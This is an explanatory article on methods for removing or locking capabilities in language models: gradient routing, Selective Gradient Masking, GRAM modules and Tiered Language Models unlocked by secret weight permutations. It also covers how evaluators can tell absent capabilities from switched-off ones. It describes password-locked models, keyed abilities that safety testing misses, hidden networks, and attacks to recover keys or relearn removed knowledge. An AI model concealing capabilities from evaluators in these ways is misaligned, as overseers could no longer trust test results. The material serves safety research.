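Suppose two weights, a and b, both receive an input of 1, so the output is a + b. The general weight a starts at 1, the reserved weight b starts at 0, and the correct output for a training example is 3. Both weights have the same gradient, so ordinary training raises them equally, to 2 and 1. Deleting b then gives an output of 2, because half of the increase is in a. Gradient routing changes only b, raising it to 2, so deleting b returns the output to 1, as if the model had never trained on the example.

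The general weight always contributes to the prediction, so the reserved weights only have to supply what the rest of the network lacks, and a small number of them can be enough.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a network that compresses each image into 32 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Digits 0 to 4 could update only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. The team then trained a separate network to rebuild every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. This second network could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Withholding half of the digits from training would not have achieved this, because networks trained on one half could still encode the other half with low error.

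The team used three steps, called Expand, Route, Ablate, to remove a subject from a language model. They added neurons to some layers of a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. On selected words in the forest stories, they lowered the step size for the original neurons, sometimes below zero, which moves a weight in the direction that makes the prediction worse. Then they deleted the added neurons and repaired the damage with a few steps of training on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the subject better than any other method they tried, including training from scratch without the labelled stories.

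### Why unlabelled text collects in the same place

Gradient routing seems to affect more text than the labels cover, whereas a filter can remove only text that somebody has identified. In another test, on a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed every prediction of the word "California" to a single entry in the activations between layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which the team had routed. The paper calls this effect absorption.

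Even without a mask, learning from unlabelled text could concentrate in the reserved units. The gradient for a weight leading out of a unit is the error at the output multiplied by the unit's activation. Suppose that, after training on labelled Spanish text, a reserved unit has an activation of 2 on Spanish and a general unit has 0.5. On an unlabelled Spanish sentence with an error of 1, the reserved unit's outgoing weight gets a gradient of 2 and the general unit's gets 0.5. If the reserved unit already supplies most of the right answer, the error may be only 0.2, which reduces the general weight's gradient to 0.1 and leaves the general weights less to learn. Both effects require the reserved units to be active while the model trains on the unlabelled text.

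### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested absorption more directly, using a stricter version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. In every block of the model they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which run in parallel, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in the feed-forward layer that follows. The reserved parameters include the weights leading into and out of those parts. Training then depends on the label:

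| Text | Prediction uses | Training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | The whole model | All weights |

The middle row prepares the model to work without its reserved part. Once training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

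The 2024 version blocked the gradient at the activations of general units. This protects the weights leading into a unit but not those leading out, because the gradients of the outgoing weights depend only on the unit's activation and the error further along the network. It also distorts the gradients that earlier layers receive. Selective Gradient Masking computes the complete gradient, then discards the entries for general weights.

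Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories and put those stories in the unlabelled pool. At every share above zero, their method removed Spanish better than either the 2024 version or a filter that discarded only the labelled stories, but the model learned English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final error on English was about what the model trained on filtered data had reached after 80% of its training.

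They also measured how much Spanish got into the general weights. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, which was 0.7% here. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. Their method's leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

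These figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely small probabilities to some words, which raises the error without removing any more knowledge. The team corrected for this in their other tests but not in this one.

The gradients partly support absorption. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, slightly larger from English. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The test used a model trained with perfect labels. It therefore shows that absorption can continue once the reserved weights have specialised, but not that it will start with poor labels.

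Every story in the "confidently English" set really was English, so the bilingual test also did not include the most damaging kind of mistake. A Spanish story in that set would have trained only the general weights, because the reserved weights would have been switched off and unable to absorb any of it.

The second test used data with natural labelling errors. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A classifier assigned one topic to each article, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain plenty of biology. For comparison, a weak filter dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

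The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same error. A high figure means successful removal on biology, but an unwanted loss of performance on everything else.

| | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

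The loss of general knowledge is 5% in this analysis, though the paper also gives it as 6%, both relative to a model trained on everything. The filtered models have negative figures because they used the computation saved on biology to train longer on other subjects. A developer who chose this method over filtering would therefore give up more than 5%.

To test whether the knowledge of biology was really gone, the team retrained all parameters on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the error on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after Selective Gradient Masking and 50 after Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a fine-tuning method that corrupts a finished model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. The claim that relearning takes seven times as long comes from this comparison.

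The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps of retraining, and the weakly filtered one needed 325, so masking removed knowledge of biology about as well as leaving the labelled articles out of training. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the biology in the original dataset, so the retraining amounted to teaching the subject again.

Since the masked model was slightly worse in general, the team also retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, when their general ability was similar to the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model recovered at about the same pace as the weakly filtered one. Its error on biology fell faster at the start, which suggests that the original training had left it with some biology knowledge that was easy to recover.

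A switch must also leave the knowledge usable when it is on, and here the method did badly. Before deletion, the model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training, a shortfall of 85%. The reserved weights were too few to learn the subject properly by themselves. A looser version, with more reserved units and some weights open to all text, reduced the shortfall before deletion to 30%. Its shortfall after deletion was 88%, so it removed the knowledge a little less thoroughly than the original version.

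### One core and a module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set out to make the "on" setting work as well as the "off" setting, and for several subjects at once. Their method, published in July 2026, is called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM. It adds a small module for each restricted subject beside the feed-forward part of every layer, which the paper calls the core MLP. The layer's output is

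h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the core MLP, each other E is a module, and each m is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core MLP is always on. Attention, the embedding table and everything else in the model also belong to the shared core parameters.

In GRAM, the label on the training data determines which module is used during training. The developer switches modules on or off when the model is in use, so a question about a restricted topic can't turn on a restricted module. A mixture-of-experts model instead uses a learned router to choose its modules.

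Training handles two kinds of batch:

1. On text about a restricted subject, say virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core only with a set probability.
2. On general text, the core makes the prediction and training updates it. With another set probability, the program also switches on one module at random and updates that too.

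Modules are randomly activated on general text during training because a module that had never processed such text could disrupt the model's handling of it when switched on. If a user with access to virology asks about French history, the virology module still adds its output at every layer. Training the core with a module occasionally switched on makes the core's performance depend less on which modules are on.

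Each set of parameters has its own optimizer, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights, so training can skip a module's update completely. GRAM uses AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If a module's running average is 1 and its next gradient is 0, the new average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so without the skip, the module's weights would still change on text that shouldn't affect them.

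In the experiments summarized in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights were frozen for only part of the training on restricted text. In the main test, they also learned from half of the restricted batches. Anthropic, an AI company, collaborated on the research, but its summary describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on restricted text.

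A capability profile is the set of abilities a model has under one setting of its switches. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 settings: one with every module off, four with one on, six with two on, four with three on, and one with all four on. Training a separate filtered model for each setting would take sixteen runs, while GRAM takes one. The published results cover the settings with no modules, one module, or all four modules on, but not the ten with two or three on.

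### Measuring ability in units of training

The experiments measure how well a model predicts text on a subject. Raw prediction error is hard to compare between subjects, because reducing it gets steadily more expensive. Roland and colleagues convert it into a compute ratio,

compute ratio = L⁻¹(error of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final error of the baseline).

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the text. L is a curve fitted to the baseline's error during training, and its inverse, L⁻¹, gives the training step at which the baseline reached a given error.

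For example, suppose the baseline's error on virology after s training steps is 20/s^0.25, which is 2.0 after 10,000 steps. With the virology module off, the tested model has an error of 2.2. The baseline reached that error after (20/2.2)⁴ ≈ 6,830 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.68. An error 10% higher than the baseline's therefore corresponds to 32% less training. If the tested model's error were 1.95, which is lower than the baseline's, the ratio would be 1.11.

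A filtered model, which has never trained on virology, still gets a ratio well above zero, because much of what helps to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and scientific phrasing that it learns from other text. A ratio of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that a model has kept 68% of its virology knowledge. The fair target for a removed subject is the filtered model's ratio.

### What the modules keep and remove

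The smallest test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with four other methods. Filtering trains a separate model for each profile. The adapter version trains a model on general stories and then fits a low-rank adapter for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, fine-tunes a trained model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted text. DEMix gives each topic its own full block and has no shared core MLP.

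| | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's scores are within about one point of filtering's on removed topics and within about two on everything else. The last column is needed because removed knowledge can be easy to restore. After MaxEnt, a brief retraining on 128 stories per topic brought the removed topics almost back to the baseline. DEMix scores low on removed topics because it learned little overall, as each of its blocks had to learn basic language from a small share of the stories.

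The effect is visible in the stories the model writes. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The scores on these stories also depend on the two probabilities. When the team never activated a random module on general text, the score for general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. At moderate probabilities, both scores were about 0.93. When a module was always active, the score with all modules off fell to 0.79 because the core had come to depend on one.

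Letting restricted text update the core more often improves the abilities that are switched on but weakens removal. As the probability of these updates rose from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics switched on and from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics. After retraining, the ratio for removed topics reached 0.97 at a probability of 1, close to the baseline.

With 20 modules instead of four, general ability stayed at about 0.88, and ability on the topics that were switched on stayed at about 0.9. Removal worked slightly less well, probably because each topic had a smaller share of the restricted text.

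The more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp, a little-used programming language, stood in for specialised or private code. Each module had 49 million parameters, so the four together added about a quarter to the model's size.

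GRAM again came close to filtering on all measures, and it used a fifth of the computation to train for the five profiles. Virology reached about 0.98 with its module on. Multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 gave intermediate levels of ability in its subject, while general ability stayed about the same.

To test whether retraining could restore a removed subject, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from that subject, about half a million tokens, repeating them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The passages amounted to only 1.3% of the subject's original text, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computation could recover some of the ability even from a filtered model.

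Low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM here, both at removal and at resisting retraining, as expected given that the model underneath them never trained on the restricted text. The shape of the added part seems to matter little, since GRAM built from adapters behaved like GRAM built from ordinary modules in a smaller comparison. Training the parts along with the rest of the model rather than afterwards did make a difference.

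When Roland and colleagues switched on all four subjects together, GRAM's virology score stayed the same as with virology alone, even though GRAM had never trained with all its modules on. The model with four summed adapters got worse in every category. Activating modules at random during training may have trained GRAM's core to tolerate extra contributions, but the team say they have no clear explanation yet.

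The methods' results also differed when the team removed half of the labels in a 400-million-parameter version. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on every module for it and updated the whole model. With all its modules switched off, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 for the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. General ability was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

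This is the best evidence so far that absorption works on realistic text, though the test was narrow. Roland and colleagues had to make the modules much smaller to get good results, and they reported only the profile with everything off, so we don't know how well the restricted abilities worked when switched on. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss whole kinds of text, such as virology papers with unusual vocabulary. They list such errors as a subject for future work.

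### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size, and compared GRAM with filtered models trained only on general text and virology. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio of the removed subjects fell as models grew, and retraining recovered less.

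They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from other text. A large model has already learned general language, so more of its further improvement depends on text about the subject itself. Removing that text therefore sets a large model back more than a small one, relative to the baseline.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio can fall anyway because the baseline also improves. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to plan a particular attack, would need a different measure.

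The retraining trend also depends on the size of the attack. Every model was retrained on the same half a million tokens per subject, which is about 22% of the virology text in the 50-million-parameter model's original training set but about 0.2% of that in the 5-billion-parameter model's. Part of the apparent gain in robustness may be that the attack became smaller relative to what there was to relearn.

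The team trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and trained the largest GRAM model differently from the smaller ones. At smaller sizes, the training code added up gradients from several small batches before each update without keeping the modules' gradients separate. General text therefore diluted what the modules learned, and the team compensated by showing them restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, the team fixed the dilution but kept the extra text, which made the score for virology too high. In a check at 200 million parameters without the extra text, the fix raised the score for subjects switched on from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal almost unchanged. The error probably made GRAM look worse at smaller sizes, and it means the scaling results don't come from one consistent method.

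### Limits, objections and use

GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking both work when some labels are missing, but they still need labels. Someone has to decide before training which subjects to restrict, so a danger that nobody anticipated will have no module. Adding one later would mean ordinary fine-tuning, after the core had already learned the subject.

Knowledge that several subjects share is harder to separate. Vaccine research and weapons research draw on much of the same biology. In the Wikipedia test, filtering out only the biology articles set the model back by 7% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and masking set it back by 38%. If a dangerous ability mostly consists of facts that harmless work also needs, those facts belong in the core and no switch will remove them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this could make filtering ineffective, in which case a method that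 matches filtering would be of little use.

All the results are based on prediction error. None of the experiments tested whether a model with a module off could still help someone carry out a harmful task. The models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions. That later training updates shared weights, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation.

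In the discussion under Roland and colleagues' post on LessWrong, an online forum, a commenter asks whether GRAM stays useful once models learn continually and can re-derive whatever knowledge they lack. The reply was that GRAM, like filtering, would still help, because an attacker would have to supply large amounts of virology in the prompt. That takes computation, and a developer who runs the model could notice it and step in. This is a reasonable answer for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but it doesn't help with downloaded weights, where nobody is watching the prompts. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to be vulnerable to dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they present it as one safeguard among several.

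The research team also questions how different GRAM really is from low-rank adapters. Adapters matched it in the main tests and are much easier to add to an existing training process. GRAM did better at combining subjects and coping with missing labels, but each result comes from a single experiment. The team considers both results plausible but can't say whether they would hold elsewhere. These experiments give developers little reason to prefer GRAM if they have good labels and need only one restricted subject at a time.

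At publication, GRAM had not been applied to any of Anthropic's production models, and the company wrote, "we're not sure it ever will be." The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the method must be used from the start of a very expensive training run. AE Studio, the company that led the research, lists the paper as a spotlight at ICML, a major machine learning conference, on its project page, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

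About three weeks after AE Studio announced the research, its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named the approach as a promising way to make models with public weights safer. The developer would delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights. Nobody could then switch those modules back on, including vetted laboratories that might have a good use for them, unless the developer sent the missing weights separately.

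## Can a secret rearrangement of released weights keep some capabilities locked?

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues proposed giving the public and authorised users the same model file instead of deleting restricted knowledge before release. Their Tiered Language Model behaves like an ordinary language model when loaded normally. Authorised users also receive a secret key, which lists parts of the model to swap with one another. The rearranged model uses the same weights but has abilities that the published arrangement lacks.

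### What the key moves

The key moves whole units rather than single weights. Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two feed-forward neurons, along with the weights leading into and out of them. In the main experiments, these movable weights, called tier weights, make up about 5% of the model.

The two units in a swap always come from different layers. A layer adds up the contributions of its units, so reordering them would not change the sum. A unit that moves to another layer receives different activations, so it does something different.

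For example, a tiny model might pass two numbers through two layers of two neurons each. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the two numbers, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and adds the result to one of the numbers. Each row of a weight matrix holds one neuron's weights. In layer 1, the top neuron adds its result to the second number and the bottom neuron adds its result to the first. In layer 2, it is the other way round. The key swaps the bottom neuron of layer 1 with the top neuron of layer 2.

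| | Public arrangement | Keyed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weights | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] |
| Layer 2 weights | [[1, 1], [1, −1]] | [[0, 1], [1, −1]] |
| Input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| After layer 1 | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |
| After layer 2 | (9, 3) | (7, 4) |

The same eight weights give two different answers. Repeating the swap restores the public arrangement exactly, according to the model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, one of the team's published models. Swapping involves no arithmetic, so it avoids the rounding errors that removing a merged adapter can leave.

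Other schemes use secret permutations to lock a whole model. In *LLA* (2025), a key controls how the hardware shuffles values inside one block, and without the right key the entire model performs badly. El Feghali and colleagues needed the unkeyed model to stay useful, which makes training harder.

### Training two arrangements together

Swapping parts of a finished model mostly damages it. Randomly swapping 5% of Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, from 74.7% to 50.8%. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, though the paper mistakenly puts chance near 10%. Both arrangements therefore have to be trained together from the start.

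The first stage trains both on the same public text. The program runs the text through the public arrangement and the keyed one, then updates the weights as follows:

- Tier weights follow the gradient from the keyed arrangement only.
- All other weights follow half the gradient from each arrangement.

Suppose a neuron sits in layer 3 of the public arrangement and in layer 9 of the keyed one. Training adjusts its weights only to suit layer 9. In the public model the neuron still runs in layer 3, where its output is little use, so training adjusts the other 95% of the weights to work without it. This prepares the public model for later changes to the neuron.

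The second stage freezes that 95% and trains only the tier weights on the private data, always in the keyed arrangement. It minimizes

keyed model's error on private text + β KL(public model before ‖ public model now),

where β is 0.1 and the KL divergence compares the public model's predictions on public text before and during this stage. The penalty is necessary because the public model also contains the tier weights, so every change to them affects its output. Lowering β lets the keyed model learn the private material better but lets the public model drift further.

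Private text never passes through the public arrangement during training, and the weights that learn from it are in the wrong layers unless someone applies the key. In experiments, the public model did not learn the private subject, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this. Its KL term covers only public text, so it doesn't penalize the public model for getting better at the private subject. A developer would have to check the result again for every new model and subject.

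The KL term also requires keeping a frozen copy of the earlier model in memory. The team tried replacing the term with ordinary training on public text in both arrangements. The keyed model then learned Spanish much better, but performance on public text was slightly worse. This version was less reliable when the model had more than one private tier.

### Adding more tiers

Each further tier has its own key, and no two keys move the same units. A tier-2 user applies keys 1 and 2, a tier-3 user applies all three, and so on. Each pre-training step uses the public arrangement and one keyed arrangement, cycling through the keyed ones. Training on private material then proceeds one tier at a time. During tier 3's training, extra KL terms keep the predictions of tiers 1 and 2 on their own private text close to what they were before.

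El Feghali and colleagues built a three-tier model with 180 million parameters and trained its tiers on German, Turkish and Spanish, using 2 billion tokens for each language. Every tier learned its language and kept it during later stages. Error on public text varied by less than 0.005 nats (units of negative log-likelihood computed with natural logarithms). For comparison, the team's 180-million and 650-million-parameter models differ by 0.34 nats.

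The tiers are cumulative, so three keys give four trained arrangements, including the public one. A user can't get Spanish without also getting German and Turkish. Someone could apply the third key alone, but the model wasn't trained in that arrangement. The scheme suits ranked clearances better than separate permissions for subjects such as chemistry and cybersecurity. Removable modules can provide those separate permissions.

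### What the experiments found

The two-tier experiments used models with 180 and 650 million parameters, pre-trained on 18 and 65 billion tokens of English web text. The private material was a new language, the ability to follow instructions, or a set of invented facts.

| Private material | Parameters | Keyed arrangement | Public arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650 million | Error on Spanish fell steadily | No improvement |
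| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 650 million | Win rate above 85% | Win rate about 15% |
| Biographies of 400 invented people | 180 million | Recalled every fact tested | Recalled none |

Neither arrangement got worse at English in the Spanish test. A test with Portuguese gave similar results. The keyed model's Spanish was still poor, as expected for a model this size. Given the prompt "The capital of Spain is" in Spanish, its output described the capital as one of the cities in the province of Madrid. The public model repeated fragments of the prompt.

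The win rates for following instructions come from a language model that judged which of two answers was better. The two figures add up to 100%, so the judge apparently compared the keyed arrangement with the public one. The keyed arrangement's win rate started at about 50% and passed 85% within 500 training steps. This shows a clear difference between the arrangements, but beating a model with no instruction training is a low standard.

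The biographies give the clearest measure of leakage. Each person had an age, profession, hobby and salary, and the models were given three of these and had to supply the fourth. The salaries were not round numbers, which made them hard to guess. After about 25 passes through the data, the keyed model got every answer right, while the public model still got none.

With the second arrangement, the 180-million-parameter public model needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error on public text. After training on Spanish, the keyed model had a similar error to an ordinary model with the same share of its weights trained.

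Running both arrangements at every step also doubles the computation. The team cut the extra computation to about 5% by running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps. The public model did no worse, and the keyed model came close to the one trained at every step. After training on Spanish, the difference almost disappeared.

Keys also take little space. For the 650-million-parameter model, El Feghali and colleagues estimate that a key needs at least 12.71 KiB, compared with 11 MiB for a low-rank adapter of roughly equal performance. At 100 billion parameters, the estimates are 266 KiB and 1.9 GiB. The saving is small relative to the total download, because every user has to download the model anyway and the adapter is only 1% of its size.

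Applying a key takes about 1 millisecond for the 180-million-parameter model and 41 milliseconds for a 30-billion-parameter model. The current program copies and rewrites the affected weights, so requests for different tiers can't easily share a batch. The team suggests that future software could leave the weights in place and look up each unit's position, but it has not built this.

### How hard is it to find the key?

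El Feghali and colleagues calculate the exact number of possible keys and test whether an attacker can use part of a key, clues in the weights or part of the private data. They do not prove that the lock is secure.

If a model has N places for units of one kind and a key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is

N! / ((N − 2k)! 2ᵏ k!).

With six places and two swaps, there are 15 ways to choose the four units and three ways to pair them, which makes 45 keys. The formula slightly overstates the total because it includes some swaps within a layer, which the team doesn't use.

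The team's timing tests list 878 neuron swaps and two head swaps for the 180-million-parameter model. Even an attacker who knew exactly which 1,756 neurons moved would have more than 2^8,000 ways to pair them, far too many to try. (The paper puts the smallest possible file for this key at 5.85 KiB, or about 48,000 bits, which doesn't fit these counts. Writing both places of all 880 swaps with 17 bits each, enough to number 131,072 places, would take about 30,000 bits. Either figure is large enough for this argument.)

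If a program generates the swaps from a seed, an attacker who knows the program only has to search the possible seeds. A random 128-bit seed is still safe from guessing because it has 2^128 possible values, but a password with 40 bits of entropy is not. At 1 millisecond per attempt, a thousand processors could apply all 2^40 resulting keys to the small model in about 13 days, plus the time needed to test each result.

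An attacker could also improve a partial key step by step, if each correct swap made the model noticeably better. The team tested this on the biographies by applying random subsets of the correct swaps, 100 of each size. Accuracy stayed near zero until the subset contained more than 90% of the key. This protects the model much better than the random sign keys used to sum models, which can still work when partly wrong.

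Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, because a model can give the right answer a rising probability long before that answer becomes its first choice. The share of words the partly keyed model got right also stayed near zero, but the team doesn't report how much probability the model gave the correct words. The result therefore doesn't rule out a gradual signal that an attacker could follow.

The published weights contain some clues about which units move. After private training, tier neurons tend to have smaller weights than other neurons. A simulated attacker that knew the number of tier units picked that many units with the smallest weights. In the biography model, about 54% of its picks were right, compared with roughly 5% for random picks. In the three-tier model, the best combined attack got about 41% right. These clues don't show which units to swap with each other.

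A huge number of possible arrangements is necessary for security but doesn't prove it. El Feghali and colleagues compare the key to a cryptographic secret in their main text, but in their limitations section they acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof, that the partial-key results are not a formal guarantee, and that attackers with more computing power could try a structured search or analyse the model's activations. In a different setting, where companies disguise the weights of models that run on a user's own device, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several published schemes based on permutation and similar steps shared a weakness.

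### Getting the capability without the key

An attacker who wants a Spanish-speaking model can train the public arrangement of the weights on Spanish text, without knowing the secret one. The number of possible keys doesn't affect this attack, because the model learns Spanish from the attacker's data rather than from the locked weights.

The paper's retraining test doesn't measure how hard this would be. An attacker without the key trained all the weights of the public arrangement on 200 of the 400 biographies, and the model was then tested on the other 200. The same test covered an ordinary model and a tiered model that had never seen any biographies. All three learned the first 200 biographies at similar rates and recalled nothing about the rest, even after 100 passes.

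This is good evidence that ordinary retraining doesn't release the stored facts, whereas a few examples can often restore abilities in a model locked by a password in the prompt. But the facts in this test were unrelated, so knowing one person's salary didn't help with another's. A language is different because the grammar and vocabulary learned from one sentence apply to others. The test therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could recover a general skill from a small sample.

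Teaching Spanish to the 180-million-parameter keyed model took 2 billion tokens and about two and a half hours on eight H100 processors, which gives a rough idea of what relearning it from scratch would take. An ordinary model reached a similar error with the same amount of text. An attacker with that text could presumably do much the same with the public arrangement, though the team didn't test this. The lock would add little protection for an ability that an attacker can train with widely available data. It would be more useful for knowledge from private records or unpublished research, which an attacker can't collect elsewhere.

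Other researchers treat relearning as a separate problem. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies whether a released model can acquire a chosen capability from clean new data while staying useful for other purposes. A permutation key does not make the public model harder to train. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult enough.

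The scheme also assumes that the key stays secret. The key is small enough to send in a message. Everyone in a tier receives the same key, so a leaked copy doesn't identify who leaked it. An authorised user could also apply the key and publish the rearranged weights, which anyone could then use without a key.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a password or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing them, as Casper and colleagues point out. Releasing a new version with a new key wouldn't protect the old one. Every downloaded copy already contains the private material, so it would also be exposed if someone discovered a better attack years later.

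Withholding an adapter is safer in this respect, because the results of private training never leave the developer. El Feghali and colleagues object that this makes the release less open and hinders outside research. Their own method publishes every weight, but outsiders without the key can't run the locked model, so they can study its private abilities only in scrambled form. Unlike a variable-rank model, though, their method restricts access after release.

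The evidence so far comes from small models and harmless material. El Feghali and colleagues used Spanish, instructions and invented biographies as substitutes for sensitive abilities, which models this small are too weak to have. They acknowledge that larger models might leak private material in new ways. Dangerous abilities may also share more knowledge with ordinary abilities than Spanish or invented biographies do, and the key would protect only what the private training added.

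### Testing released weights

The method matters for safety testing even if few developers ever use it, because testing a model only in its default arrangement can miss some of what its weights can do. Somebody who tested the 650-million-parameter model in that arrangement would correctly report that it could not write Spanish, but the same weights produce some Spanish after a rearrangement that adds no new information about the language.

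El Feghali and colleagues disclose the second arrangement, but another developer might not. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) had already found, in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, that a network can contain a second, undisclosed network.

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators of open models should also test what happens when users modify them, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that don't appear under ordinary questioning. Such tests would be more realistic but could still miss a keyed ability. In the biography experiment, the tiered model had memorized 200 biographies that were not in the attacker's retraining data. After 100 passes of retraining, it revealed nothing from them and scored the same as models that had never learned the facts.

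The unusual weight sizes might help a tester detect a keyed model. But the team measured them in models it knew had keys, using the number of tier units, and did not test whether the sizes could distinguish a keyed model from an ordinary one. A tester also cannot search all the possible arrangements.

Testers therefore need information from the developer as well as the weights. If the developer discloses its keys, they can examine every arrangement it trained, which means four sets of tests for a three-tier model. Records of the training data and code would help testers check that the list of keys is complete, since a locked ability must come from some training run. McGill-NLP publishes the key files for its *TLM-70M* and *TLM-20M* models alongside the weights. The team pre-trained these models only on public web text and gave them no private material, so anyone can study both arrangements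 of each model without exposing a restricted capability.

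## How can one tell whether a capability is absent or only switched off?

A language model that fails a virology exam may be in any of three states. The capability was *never learned* if training didn't teach it, was *removed* if the weights once contained it but no longer do, and is *switched off* if the weights still contain it but the current selector doesn't use it.

A capability can be absent from one copy of a model and only switched off in another. For example, a developer might delete a virology module from the published file but keep it, switched off, in a copy on a server.

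### Why a low score can't settle it

A model can get the same test score whether a capability is absent or only switched off. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask for a professional translation, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the missing ability. A low score shows only that the model doesn't exhibit the capability under the prompts that were tried. Showing that no prompt would work is much harder, and even that wouldn't rule out a capability unlocked by a secret key, which isn't a prompt.

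Even a detailed comparison of two models' outputs wouldn't be enough to show that a capability is absent. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. Judged by its outputs, it had lost its Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one improved much faster. The same happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

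Scores can also be misleadingly high. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a four-option test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that doesn't show the options together.

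### Measuring the cost of relearning

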